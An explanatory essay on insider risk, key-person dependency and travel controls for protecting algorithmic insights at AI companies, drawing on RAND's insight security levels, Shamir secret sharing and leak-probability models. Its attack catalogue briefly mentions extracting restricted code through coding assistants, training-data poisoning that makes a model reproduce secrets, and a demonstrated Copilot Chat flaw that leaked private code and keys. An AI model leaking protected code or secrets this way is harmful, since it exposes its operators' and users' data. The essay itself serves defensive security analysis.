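# Secrets Held in People's Memory: Insider Risk, Key-Person Dependency and Travel Controls in AI Development

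## What AI companies need to keep secret, and who knows it

Companies that build large AI models keep some of their secrets on computers and some in the heads of their staff. Encryption, passwords and locked rooms protect what is on the computers but do little to protect what a researcher remembers. Keeping secrets in people's memory raises concerns about insider risk, the danger that someone with legitimate access will pass secrets on, deliberately or not, and key-person dependency, the degree to which work relies on knowledge that one or a few people hold. Governments, weapons programmes and chip makers faced both long before AI companies did, and they tried background checks, dividing secrets among staff, employment contracts and sometimes limits on who could leave the country.

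The researcher Luo Fuli's recent move from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek to the Beijing electronics company Xiaomi is an ordinary example of the problem. Ngo (2025), in *Chinese AI prodigy Luo Fuli leaves DeepSeek for Xiaomi*, reported that she had confirmed on the social network X that she now headed the team that builds Xiaomi's MiMo language models. According to The Standard's *AI prodigy Luo Fuli joins Xiaomis large model team*, she had been one of the key developers of the large language model DeepSeek-V2. In December 2025 she presented MiMo-V2-Flash, which TMTPost's *Luo Fuli Debuts Xiaomi MiMo-V2-Flash MoE Model at 2025 Ecosystem Partner Conference* (2025) described as three times as fast as DeepSeek V3.2 and cheaper to run. DIGITIMES's *Ex-DeepSeek insider Fuli Luo targets former employer with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5* reported that the next series, MiMo-V2.5, followed in April under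 her leadership.

Such moves are common, and the problem can arise even when no one does anything wrong. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* that Google lost two senior researchers to these rivals within one week in June 2026.

When someone like Luo leaves, the old employer can collect her laptop and badge, close her accounts and replace any passwords or cryptographic keys she knew. Security engineers call taking back access in this way revocation. It makes a remembered password useless, but it can't do the same to a remembered method. If she knows which of two designs won an unpublished comparison, or which promising idea a team wasted three months on, she will still know it at her next company.

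### Weights, code, insights and skill

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and companies store them in files far too large for anyone to memorise. Source code is the text of the programs a company uses to train and run its models. A complete training pipeline can have tens of thousands of lines. An engineer who worked on it will remember how it is put together, but she can't recite it.

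An algorithmic insight is a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems, whether written down or remembered. This definition is adapted from *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND. One of the report's examples is the finding that, with a fixed amount of computing power, it is better in some conditions to train a smaller model on more text than a larger model on less. Researchers published this finding in 2022, but if it had stayed secret, anyone who knew it could have revealed it in one sentence.

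Tacit knowledge is skill that a person can use but cannot fully write down. Engineers use it, for example, to judge from a wobbling error curve whether an expensive training run will recover by itself or the team should go back to an earlier saved state. They learn to do this largely by sitting through many runs. By contrast, gradient clipping, a standard technique that caps the size of the corrections a model receives during training, takes only a line of code.

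The distinction between a remembered insight and tacit skill matters because a stranger can learn an insight over dinner, while skill mostly stays with the person who has it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define insights broadly to include methods for training a model, improving it afterwards (such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to make a model more helpful), and running it cheaply. They exclude weights, raw datasets and general knowledge that is already public. A single insight often exists in several forms. A training recipe may be in code, in internal documents and in the memory of the people who wrote it, so securing the code and documents does not secure what those people remember.

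Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between how valuable an idea is and how much information someone would have to take to steal it. Their main example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design on which today's language models are based. Participants in their workshop said the idea was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

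People outside the research team often hold such knowledge too. Some insights stay with a handful of researchers, but the company has to share many others with engineers and IT staff before it can use them. Executives also see a good deal in slide presentations.

### Kinds of insider

An insider is someone with legitimate access, including a current employee, a contractor or a person about to leave. In the RAND framework, a disclosure is unauthorised if the person wasn't allowed to transfer the information, even if they were allowed to access it. For example, a researcher who may read a document acts without authorisation by passing it to a rival. Insiders come to make such disclosures in very different ways.

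Someone who talks carelessly means no harm and may never learn that they caused any. An adversary can exploit this through conversational elicitation, which means drawing out secrets through seemingly innocent talk. AI research is well suited to this because researchers are used to discussing methods openly, they mingle at conference receptions and poster sessions, and even an attentive employee may not know which technical details her company considers secret and which it is about to publish.

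The thief acts on his own initiative, perhaps out of a grudge or to start a company. He typically copies files, and the employer at least has a chance of detecting the copying.

A recruited or coerced employee works for somebody else. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite two Americans who became spies, Ana Montes, whose recruiters appealed to her political convictions, and Robert Hanssen, who wanted money. Coercion can begin when an adversary persuades the target to commit a seemingly trivial breach, then reveals that it was serious and threatens to report it unless the target keeps cooperating. Long-term romantic relationships are another established method.

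A planted hire is already the adversary's agent before applying for the job. The adversary must first train the agent into a strong candidate, which is expensive and takes years, though a state may already have suitable people whom it trained for other purposes.

Even an employee who leaves in good faith, returning everything and copying nothing, will use what she learned to solve problems at her new job. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that former employees may not even recognise that something they know is proprietary, and suggest non-disclosure agreements and exit interviews. These can remind a person of her duties, but they can't separate her general competence from her former employer's secrets, and she may be unable to separate them herself. Monitoring will not help much either, since there is no suspicious act to detect.

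RAND compares insiders with outside attackers on a five-step scale of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, first published in its 2024 report on securing model weights. OC1 is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. OC2 is a capable individual professional with several weeks and $10,000. OC3 is ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million. OC4 is a hundred people with a year, $10 million and the backing of a state. OC5 is a thousand people with years of time and up to $1 billion, an operation that a leading state reserves for its top priorities. RAND places insiders at OC3. An insider has far less money and expertise than a criminal syndicate but starts with access that the syndicate lacks, and robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. This rating fits an employee who acts alone, but a planted hire is part of a larger operation, which it makes more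 sense to rate by whoever funds it.

### Leakage and loss

When an employee leaves, a rival may gain what they know (leakage, a failure of confidentiality), and the old employer may no longer be able to use it (loss, a failure of availability). The RAND report covers leakage and discusses availability only where it affects confidentiality, so its recommendations do not settle how a company should balance preventing leakage against preventing loss.

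A company can lose knowledge when an employee leaves, even if no rival gains it. Jerry Tworek, who ran the OpenAI team working on reasoning models, which handle problems through long chains of logical steps, left after nearly seven years. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years* did not name a new employer. No rival had visibly gained from his departure, but OpenAI could no longer readily consult him. The harm to OpenAI is hard to judge from outside. He belonged to a core group behind the company's o1 and o3 models, so his colleagues presumably know much of what he knew. In the strict sense, a key person is someone whose loss would stop or seriously delay a project, and fame or a senior title does not prove that someone meets that definition.

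Google's dealings with Noam Shazeer involve both risks. Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, then left in 2021 to found a chatbot company, Character.AI. Google got him back three years later through a licensing agreement that valued Character.AI at $2.5 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*. He then co-led the development of Gemini, and in June 2026 he announced that he was leaving for OpenAI to lead research on model architecture. The $2.5 billion is a poor measure of his value alone, because the deal also covered a licence. The case still suggests that regaining a person's knowledge can be expensive and that the company may lose it again.

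The two risks pull against each other. Suppose that *n* people know a method, that each of them leaks it in a given year with probability *p*, that each becomes unavailable with probability *q*, and that all this happens independently. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which rises with every person who learns the method. The chance that nobody who knows it is left is *q*ⁿ, which falls. With made-up values of 2% for *p* and 10% for *q*:

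| People who know the method | Chance of a leak in a year | Chance of losing everyone who knows it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 2 | 4% | 1% |
| 3 | 6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 18% | practically nil |

On these numbers, the second and third people to know a secret provide nearly all the protection against loss, and everyone after that mostly adds to the risk of a leak. The independence assumption makes the figures in the right-hand column look better than they should, since colleagues often leave together, sometimes for the same new company. It also treats leaking and leaving as separate events, when a move to a rival may be both.

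Compartmentalisation means dividing secret information so that each person can reach only the part their work needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make it their central principle, partly because it reduces *n*, the number of people with complete knowledge. But a company that reduces *n* to one has created a key person. Writing down what people know helps prevent its loss, at least for knowledge that can be written down, but it also creates a document that someone could steal.

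### How much an insight is worth

The usual argument for protecting insights begins with how quickly they accumulate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely on a measurement of language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. That is one and a half halvings a year, or a gain of about 2.8 times, hence their figure of a roughly threefold yearly gain in "effective compute" (actual computing power multiplied by the gain in efficiency). At that rate, a company using current methods gets as much from one chip as a company using last year's methods gets from about three.

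A stolen insight can also improve many models, while a stolen weight file gives the thief only one, which he can run immediately. A thief who had learned how to do reinforcement learning from human feedback before it was published could have improved every language model he trained from then on, but only if he had the chips, data and competent engineers to train them. The same secret may therefore be worth a great deal to a large rival and very little to a small one, unless the small one can sell it.

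The threefold figure is much less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an informal essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a best guess of about tenfold a year when training after the initial phase is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Estimates for the initial phase alone range from 1.1 to 300 times a year, including error bars. The author concedes that one critic's objection could mean growth is as much as nine times slower than the author estimated in an earlier paper. There is still a decent case for "several times a year", which is consistent with all the different methods, but not for any particular number.

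These estimates cover the progress of a whole field, much of it published, so they do not measure the value of companies' secrets. The Epoch essay attributes a large part of the gain to better training data. RAND's definition includes clever ways of filtering or generating data but excludes the datasets themselves, which a company can secure like any other files. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured gain may come from growing computing budgets rather than many new ideas, because a few innovations help more at larger scale. In its experiments, as Epoch AI recounts them, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The experiments were small, and real models are far larger. If the pattern holds, though, the rivals with the most chips have the most to gain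 from what a departing researcher remembers.

The rate of progress also affects an insight's shelf life, meaning how long it stays valuable before rivals find it independently or something better replaces it. Suppose a secret method cuts the required computing power to a third. If the field's efficiency improves threefold a year, an average competitor makes up the difference by other means in about twelve months. At a tenfold rate this takes a little under six months, and at twofold, the low end of the Epoch range, about nineteen. A contract that keeps a researcher away from rivals for a year would therefore outlast the secret at the tenfold rate but expire too early at the twofold rate.

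## What security theory says about secrets held in memory

A contract like that depends on the former employee keeping her word. Security engineers prefer designs that still work when somebody breaks a promise, and they usually assume that an attacker already knows most of how a system works. The linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote the classic statement of this assumption in 1883, when a French military journal published his six requirements for ciphers, which turn messages into text an enemy can't read.

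### Keys and methods

A cipher has a method, the steps that scramble a message, and a key, a word or number that sets up those steps for one group of users. Kerckhoffs's second requirement, which cryptographers now call Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the method should not have to be secret, so that an enemy can capture it without causing trouble. His third, as translated in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, is that the users must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like.

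It makes sense to put all the secrecy into the key because a key is easier to replace than a cipher. An army that gives every regiment the same cipher can't expect to keep it secret for long, and replacing it means retraining every clerk, while replacing a key takes one message.

Kerckhoffs wanted the cipher key kept in people's heads, so that an enemy who captured a clerk's papers would not find it. If the clerk deserted, his former side would change the key, and what he remembered would become useless.

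An algorithmic insight breaks the principle because the method itself is the secret. When a researcher leaves a company that has found a better way to train models, the company has no key to change. A stolen key only opens its owner's messages, so the owner can make it worthless by replacing it. But a training method works on anybody's chips, so a rival who had learned it could keep using it even if the company found a different method that worked equally well.

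The company can still encrypt the documents that describe the method, which is consistent with Kerckhoffs's advice. Encryption keeps out everyone who lacks the key, but an authorised reader remembers what she has read. Changing the key after she leaves stops her from reading new documents. Revocation therefore has some value against memory, at least in a field that moves quickly, because what she remembers becomes outdated.

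### Limiting what one person can reach or do

When secrecy has to depend on people, security engineers try to limit the harm any one person could cause. Under the rule of least privilege, each person and each program gets only the access their work requires. Dual control requires two people for a sensitive action, such as two employees turning their keys to open a bank vault. Split knowledge divides the secret itself so that nobody knows all of it. Kerckhoffs wanted the opposite of dual control for his telegraph clerks. His fifth requirement was that one person should be able to operate the system alone, and his reason still applies, because every action that needs a second person takes longer and sometimes the second person isn't there.

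Least privilege works for ideas as well as files, provided that the company applies it before people hear an idea, because they cannot leak what they never learned. Deciding who needs to know is difficult. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often have to combine insights from several areas, and a researcher may not realise that another team's result would solve her problem until somebody tells her about it.

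Dual control helps less with secrets held in memory. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include two-person access to the most sensitive insights among their stricter measures. This should stop anyone from copying a document alone, for example by quietly photographing it. But if two people open the document together, both learn what it says, so dual control can increase the number of people who know the secret.

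### Splitting a key and splitting an idea

Simply cutting a secret into parts protects it poorly. If one manager knows the first three digits of a six-digit safe combination and another knows the last three, either can open the safe in at most 1,000 guesses, while an outsider might need a million.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to divide a secret into pieces so that anyone with too few of them learns nothing about it. He began with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock their documents in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, the cabinet needs a separate lock for each group of five scientists, which no one in that group can open but everyone else can. That takes 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

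Shamir's alternative uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, while many lines pass through a single point. Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two of three executives should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random slope, say 4, and calculates points on the line *y* = 7 + 4*x*, where *y* equals the secret when *x* is 0. The computer counts from 0 to 10 and then starts again at 0, as a clock starts again after 12, so 11 becomes 0 and 15 becomes 4.

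| Executive | *x* | 7 + 4*x* | Piece |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Ben | 2 | 15 | 4 |
| Chloe | 3 | 19 | 8 |

Anna and Ben can see from their two pieces that the line rises by 4 at each step, so one step before Anna's 0 it was at −4, which is 7 on this circle. On his own, Ben knows only that the line passes through 4 when *x* is 2. For each possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one slope would take the line through that point, and the computer was equally likely to choose any slope, so his piece doesn't help him guess the secret. In the general scheme, which requires *k* people, the computer uses a curve of the form *D* + *a*₁*x* + … + *a*ₖ₋₁*x*ᵏ⁻¹, where *D* is the secret and the other coefficients are random.

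The scheme allows a kind of revocation for things people remember. Suppose Ben leaves and has memorised his 4. Shamir notes that a company has deleted a leaver's piece only if it is inaccessible "even to himself", which nobody can arrange for a number in Ben's head. But the company can draw a new line through the same secret. With a slope of 9, Anna's new piece is 5 and Chloe's is 1, and both destroy their old ones. If Ben later talks Anna into helping him, his old 4 and her new 5 give the wrong answer, 6.

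Shamir wanted to solve the same problem of leakage and loss that companies have with their staff. He observed that a key is most secure in a single well-guarded location, such as a human brain, but that one sudden death could then make it inaccessible. Extra copies protect against loss but increase the danger of betrayal. Splitting the key can reduce both risks. Suppose, using invented figures, that each person independently has a 2% chance of leaking what he holds in a given year and a 15% chance of leaving and taking it with him. If one person holds the whole key, these are also the chances that the key is leaked or lost. If five people each hold a piece and any three pieces are enough to recover the key, it is leaked or lost only when at least three people leak or leave, so the chance of a leak falls to about 0.008% and the chance of loss to about 2.7%.

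A company can't get this benefit for an idea that people have to understand. In one of Shamir's examples, executives carry magnetic cards, and a machine that signs cheques accepts any three cards, assembles the signature key, signs and then destroys the key. No executive ever learns the key. A researcher, however, uses an insight about training largely to decide what to try next, and she can't do that with a random number that reveals nothing about the insight. If three colleagues combine their pieces so that she can read the document, she knows the whole idea from then on, and so do they if they read it with her.

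A company can instead divide its knowledge by subject, so that one team knows how to filter the data and another knows how to design the network. Each part is meaningful on its own, which makes it both useful and worth stealing. Governments have long used compartments of this kind, but the mathematical guarantee in Shamir's scheme does not apply to them.

Methods that engineers can package as software are a partial exception. Someone can run a training program that contains a shortcut without knowing what the shortcut is. Fewer people then need to know it, but those who write or repair the program still do.

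### Controls on weights and code

Model weights suit technical controls much better than remembered secrets do, because people can use a model without having a copy of it. A researcher can send questions to a server and get answers back while the file stays there. Under the second security level in RAND's 2024 report on securing weights, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues quote, companies must keep weights only on servers, never on laptops. A company can also require a colleague's approval before anyone moves or decrypts the file, and log every attempt.

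The company can also cap how much data leaves its servers each day. Each parameter in a model is one learned number, commonly stored in two bytes, so a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes. If the cap were 50 gigabytes a day, copying out the weights would take 40 days, even if the thief used the entire allowance and left none for legitimate users. Somebody watching the logs ought to notice well before then.

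The cap has three weaknesses. A thief could first compress the weights to half a byte each, with some loss of quality, and take them out in ten days. The cap limits only network traffic, so it will not stop anyone from carrying out a disk. It also only slows a theft, which can still succeed if nobody reads the logs. A company can address these weaknesses by lowering the cap, guarding the machines and having somebody on duty to read the logs.

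Code is much harder to protect in this way because it is so much smaller. A training pipeline of 50,000 lines with 40 characters each is about 2 megabytes, which would take under four seconds to send out at the permitted rate. For code, companies therefore have to rely more on software that looks for sensitive material in outgoing traffic, bans on removable disks, and restrictions on copying and screenshots, all of which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose. These controls are less dependable than a cap because they depend on recognising what is leaving, and an engineer can still photograph the screen with a phone.

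A written recipe of 6,000 characters, about three pages, is smaller still. The cap would let more than eight million copies through every day. A person who has read the recipe can also leave with what they remember of it.

| | Weights | Code | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prevent copying | Keep the file on servers, require two approvals, cap outgoing data | Ban removable disks, restrict copying and screenshots | Tell fewer people |
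| Detect copying | Log access and watch for large transfers | Log access and scan outgoing traffic | Almost impossible, since learning leaves no trace |
| Revoke | Close accounts and change keys | Close accounts and change keys | Impossible for anything already learned |
| Recover after a loss | Restore a backup | Restore a backup | Ask someone else who knows, or rediscover it |

The row on revocation slightly overstates how well a company can revoke access to weights and code. Once a thief has a working copy on his own computer, closing his account does nothing, and the company can no more take back the file than it can take back an idea. The advantage of files is that a company can let employees use them for years without losing the ability to revoke access, whereas it loses that ability with an insight as soon as it explains the insight to someone.

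Leaks from memory can sometimes be detected. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list canary traps, in which an organisation plants misinformation. If a company tells each group a slightly different false detail and one of those details turns up at a rival, the company knows roughly where the leak came from, even if the leaker never copied anything. But the company has to give its own researchers wrong information, which seems a serious drawback in work where small numerical details matter.

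### How much a person can carry out in her head

Bits provide a rough measure of the difference between memorising weights and memorising a recipe. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The calculation requires estimates of how quickly people store bits and how many bits a recipe contains.

Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, reanalysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, describes the method. The experimenters tested people minutes or days later, often with true-or-false or multiple-choice questions. In many cases they also tested people who had never seen the material, to allow for lucky or intelligent guesses. Dividing the amount remembered by the time spent on it gave close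 to 2 bits a second, whatever the material.

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon asked how well a person could guess the next letter of a text. A letter that the reader can easily predict carries little information. In one test, Shannon used a hundred passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. When his subject knew about a hundred preceding letters of a passage, the first guess at the next character was right 80 times out of 100. Shannon calculated from such results that English carries about one bit of information per letter, with bounds of 0.6 and 1.3 bits.

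A trillion parameters at two bytes each come to 16 trillion bits. A person memorising 2 bits a second continuously would need about 250,000 years to learn them. A recipe of 6,000 characters contains about 6,000 bits, which would take 50 minutes at the same rate.

Both inputs are very rough. Merkle thought Landauer's estimate was probably accurate only to within a factor of ten, so the recipe could take anything from five minutes to more than eight hours. According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a survey by Zheng and Meister found that people typically process information at around 10 bits a second across many tasks, including memory tasks. At that rate the recipe would take ten minutes and the weights about 50,000 years. Landauer's tests also gave people credit for recognising a right answer, which is easier than producing it without help, so somebody who could pass a multiple-choice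 test on a recipe might be unable to write it down.

Shannon's figure comes from a subject guessing the text of a biography, and he noted that people generally do somewhat worse at predicting scientific writing. A recipe full of unfamiliar numbers would be harder still to predict. At the extreme, a random string of letters and spaces carries 4.76 bits per character, and memorising 6,000 such characters at Landauer's rate would take four hours. But an experienced researcher doesn't need to memorise the parts of a recipe that any competent colleague would guess, and she can forget the wording as long as she remembers the idea.

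None of this changes the conclusion, because the weights contain nearly three billion times as much information as the recipe, however fast anyone memorises. Merkle estimates that a person would store somewhat more than a billion bits over a lifetime, so the weights would be thousands of times too large to memorise even in a lifetime.

Passing the recipe on is quicker than learning it. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) estimates that ordinary English conversation carries about 13 bits a second. At that rate, a 6,000-bit recipe would take just under eight minutes to pass on. The paper measured casual talk, and a listener taking notes on a training recipe would want it more slowly, but a short conversation would still be enough.

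These figures do not apply to tacit knowledge, because Landauer's method did not cover skills. Merkle gives the example of learning to ride a bicycle.

### How many people should know

If a company can neither split an insight nor take it back, its main remaining control is over who learns it. With the invented rates used above for the key, the earlier formulas give 1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ for leakage and 0.15ⁿ for loss.

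| People who know | Chance of a leak in a year | Chance of losing all of them in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 15% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 0.008% |
| 50 | 64% | practically nil |

If a leak and a total loss would do equal harm, telling a second person is clearly worthwhile, because it adds about 2 percentage points to the risk of a leak and removes nearly 13 from the risk of loss. Telling a third person raises the risk of a leak by almost exactly as much as it lowers the risk of loss. Telling a fourth makes sense only if losing the method would be more than six times as bad as leaking it.

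The answer depends on the 2%, which no one has measured well. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used much the same formula to calculate how long large conspiracies could stay secret, and estimated the leak rate from three scandals that insiders had exposed. They were the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials withheld treatment from men with syphilis, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. His rates ran from about 0.0004% to 0.025% per person per year. At the highest rate, the chance that at least one of 50 people leaks in a year is only 1.2%.

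Grimes meant these as lower limits. For PRISM, he counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as knowing the secret, and if only 300 did, the rate would be a hundred times higher. He also looked only at secrets that came out, which biases the estimate upward. Whistle-blowing is also a poor guide to how researchers behave when they change jobs. A whistle-blower takes a large personal risk to tell the public something, while a researcher can help her new employer with an old employer's method without anyone else finding out.

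Even so, the best number of people to tell changes much less than the leak rate does. If leaks and losses are equally harmful, the best number is two or three at a leak rate of 2%, and five at Grimes's highest rate, which is one-eightieth of that. Telling more than about five people therefore adds hardly any insurance against loss. A company may still have to tell fifty because they need the method for their work, but it is then accepting the risk of leaks in exchange for using the method.

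These figures again assume that people leave independently of one another. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) makes the same assumption about leaks. Group departures make a large difference to the risk of loss. Suppose that everyone who knows the method leaves at once every fifty years on average, and that each person's overall chance of leaving in a given year is still 15%. With five people, the yearly chance of losing them all rises from about 1 in 13,000 to 1 in 50. Telling fifty people instead of five would hardly reduce that chance if all fifty might leave together. A company would do better to have one of the five work in a different team, or to keep a written copy in a safe.

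Dependence has the opposite effect on leaks. If several people tend to leak on the same occasion, for instance because they all talk to the same friendly stranger at a conference, there will be fewer such occasions, and the formula overstates the chance of at least one. In the extreme case where everybody leaks together or not at all, the chance stays at 2% however many people know the secret. But the individual rate may also rise as the group grows, because information feels less secret when fifty colleagues discuss it at lunch, and a leaker is harder to identify among fifty people than among three.

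Departures matter more when they also leak the method. If a fifth of the people who leave go to a rival and use the method there, each person's yearly leak rate rises by 3 percentage points to about 5%. The yearly chance of at least one leak then rises from 10% to 23% among five people, and from 64% to 92% among fifty.

The number of people who know also grows over time, because former employees still remember. Suppose a company keeps five people informed and replaces the 15% who leave each year. After ten years, twelve or thirteen people will have learned the method. If those who left go on leaking at the original 2%, the chance of at least one leak over the decade is about 82%, compared with 64% if leavers forgot everything on their last day. Grimes's original equation mistakenly allowed this cumulative risk to fall as members of a conspiracy died. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed the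 error, and in the corrected version the risk can only rise. Few training methods are likely to stay valuable for ten years, though. Over two years, former employees add only about one percentage point to the risk.

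## How experts rate the ways insights leak and the defences

Nobody has good figures for how often researchers leak the methods they know. RAND instead asked people who attack or defend secrets for a living which leaks they considered feasible and which defences they trusted. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the results on 20 July 2026. The ratings show where specialists expect leaks to come from, but they don't provide a yearly leak rate.

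The study extends *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues catalogued ways to steal a weight file, sorted attackers into the five operational capacities, and described a security level to match each. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept this structure and defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5. ISL3, for example, should usually stop attackers at OC3, the group that includes insiders. A company can choose its levels for weights and insights separately, so it might protect weights at level 4 and insights at level 2 if it thought thieves were more likely to go after the weights.

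### How RAND collected the ratings

Twenty experts took part, ten in person at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely in their own time. Two weeks before the workshop, RAND sent them definitions and worksheets for rating attacks and defences. RAND also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each, and later asked for comments on a draft from participants and from people attending the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers.

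The experts gave yes-or-no answers on whether an attack was feasible and whether a company could mitigate it. RAND combined the answers into scores on a five-point scale, then calculated gap scores, which compare the experts' views of the attackers' capability and the defences' strength. In an invented example, an attack scores 4 for feasibility and the defences at the matching level score 2, which suggests that the level needs more measures. If the defences scored higher than the attack, that would suggest that some of the measures are unnecessary.

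### Forty-four ways to obtain an insight

The resulting catalogue has 44 attack routes in nine categories.

| Category | Routes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | Exploiting software that the company has not updated |
| Stealing credentials | 3 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining access controls | 2 | Breaking the encryption behind a login system |
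| Bypassing access controls | 2 | Finding a less secure copy of a document |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Getting restricted code out of a coding assistant |
| Human intelligence | 7 | Bribing an employee |
| Access to data or networks | 9 | Hiding a microphone in a meeting room |
| Physical access | 9 | Taking a laptop from a hotel room |
| Supply chain | 4 | Tampering with equipment during delivery |

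RAND had already listed 38 of these as ways to steal model weights. The six new ones are former employees, conversational elicitation, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, and poisoning a model's training data so that the model later reproduces secrets. Five of the six were added because a person can pick up an insight by looking or listening but could not take in a trillion parameters that way. In a 2016 experiment that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, testers at 46 companies in eight countries captured sensitive information by sight in 91% of attempts, about half of which took under 15 minutes. A training recipe might be safer than ordinary office papers, since the observer would have to recognise it.

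An adversary who uses elicitation can plan the conversation beforehand. A stranger at a poster session might remark that some technique never works on large models, then wait for a researcher who knows better to correct him. He can do the same in a technical forum or chat group, where his appearance doesn't matter. The researcher may remember the exchange as a pleasant conversation. Two of the themes RAND tracked in the workshop discussions were that people can share an insight in a 30-minute call and that knowing what does not work is valuable. An answer such as "we tried that" may therefore save a rival months of work.

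Participants consistently put human intelligence, meaning operations that target people rather than machines, at the top of their concerns. They also judged former employees a feasible route for attackers at every level, including OC1, an amateur with a few days and $1,000. Such a person couldn't break into a well-run network but could meet a former employee and talk to them. Participants judged exposed passwords, badly configured systems, social engineering (manipulating staff into helping an attack) and compromised outside software feasible at every level too.

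Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that these routes succeed mainly because of the defender's failures, so the attacker needs little skill. That explains an exposed password better than a former employee, because a company can do everything right and still have former staff who remember its methods. The one case they cite under this heading is evidence about copying rather than memory. It is the indictment of a man whom US prosecutors accused of uploading a technology company's proprietary information before leaving to start his own company.

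Companies' own AI tools can also defeat a need-to-know rule. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may reveal a restricted method in a suggestion to an engineer who has no permission to see it. In 2025, researchers demonstrated a weakness in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot Chat that let attackers extract source code and secret keys from private repositories.

### Which insights are hardest to guard

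Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect, including its size, access and medium. Size matters because a person can explain a new prompt format in a few sentences, but has to take files to steal a custom training pipeline. Access is the number of people who need the insight to do their jobs. The medium is whether the insight exists in code, in slides or only in somebody's head, and it determines which attacks could work. For example, a microphone in a meeting room will not pick up a method that nobody discusses there.

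Observability, the last of the four, is how much outsiders can infer from the finished product. Reasoning models are highly observable because a company can't sell a model that takes time to think without revealing that this approach works, though rivals still have to find out how to train one. A subtle training trick may leave no trace in the product.

Transferability and shelf life affect how much an adversary wants an insight. A transferable method works across different models, chips and tasks, while a niche one may interest almost nobody. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say some advantages last only weeks and others may last years.

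The riskiest kind of secret held in memory is a small, transferable insight that leaves no trace in the product. Rivals can't infer it, so they have a reason to seek out someone who knows it, and that person can explain it in a few minutes.

### The five levels, from exit interviews to on-site housing

The levels are cumulative and cover everything from email settings to radio shielding. This table lists the main measures that apply to staff.

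| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main measures for staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISL1 | Amateur | Non-disclosure agreements that name insights explicitly |
| ISL2 | Individual professional | Security training, formal exit procedures, sharing on a need-to-know basis |
| ISL3 | Criminal group or insider | Background screening, behavioural monitoring, spot checks, formal compartments |
| ISL4 | Standard operation by a leading state | Travel approval, relationship reporting, job rotation, searches on leaving secure areas |
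| ISL5 | Top-priority operation by a leading state | Security-cleared staff, travel restrictions, no remote work, possibly on-site housing |

At ISL2, departing staff hand in their devices, lose access to their work accounts, and must confirm that they have returned or deleted any data in their personal accounts. Managers also limit each sensitive result to the people who need it, though they rely on habit rather than software.

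ISL3 adds background checks on new staff and software that learns each user's normal behaviour. The software might raise an alert if someone who usually opens ten documents a day opened five hundred. It will not detect a researcher who remembers the ten documents she was supposed to read. Only the records of real programmes can show how often such monitoring catches thieves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL3 to constrain work noticeably, but compare it to what security-conscious defence contractors already maintain.

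At ISL4, staff need approval for foreign travel, particularly to high-risk destinations, and those with access to the most sensitive insights must report relationships that could expose them to coercion. A security team combines building-entry logs, travel, unusual meetings and the content of communications to look for suspicious patterns. People in highly privileged roles also rotate and take compulsory holidays, so that a temporary replacement might notice something wrong. The RAND study does not discuss the risk that the replacement learns the secret too.

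At ISL5, only people cleared under a single country's system may work on the most sensitive insights, and the company does not routinely share them with foreign staff. Employees may discuss insights only in approved places, even in private conversation. Travel to risky places or events requires a security review and a senior manager's approval, and the company may forbid it for some roles. Employees might have to live at or next to the facility, partly to limit unsupervised contact with outsiders. The panel did not examine whether these travel limits keep knowledge from spreading, and the historical cases are better evidence on that question.

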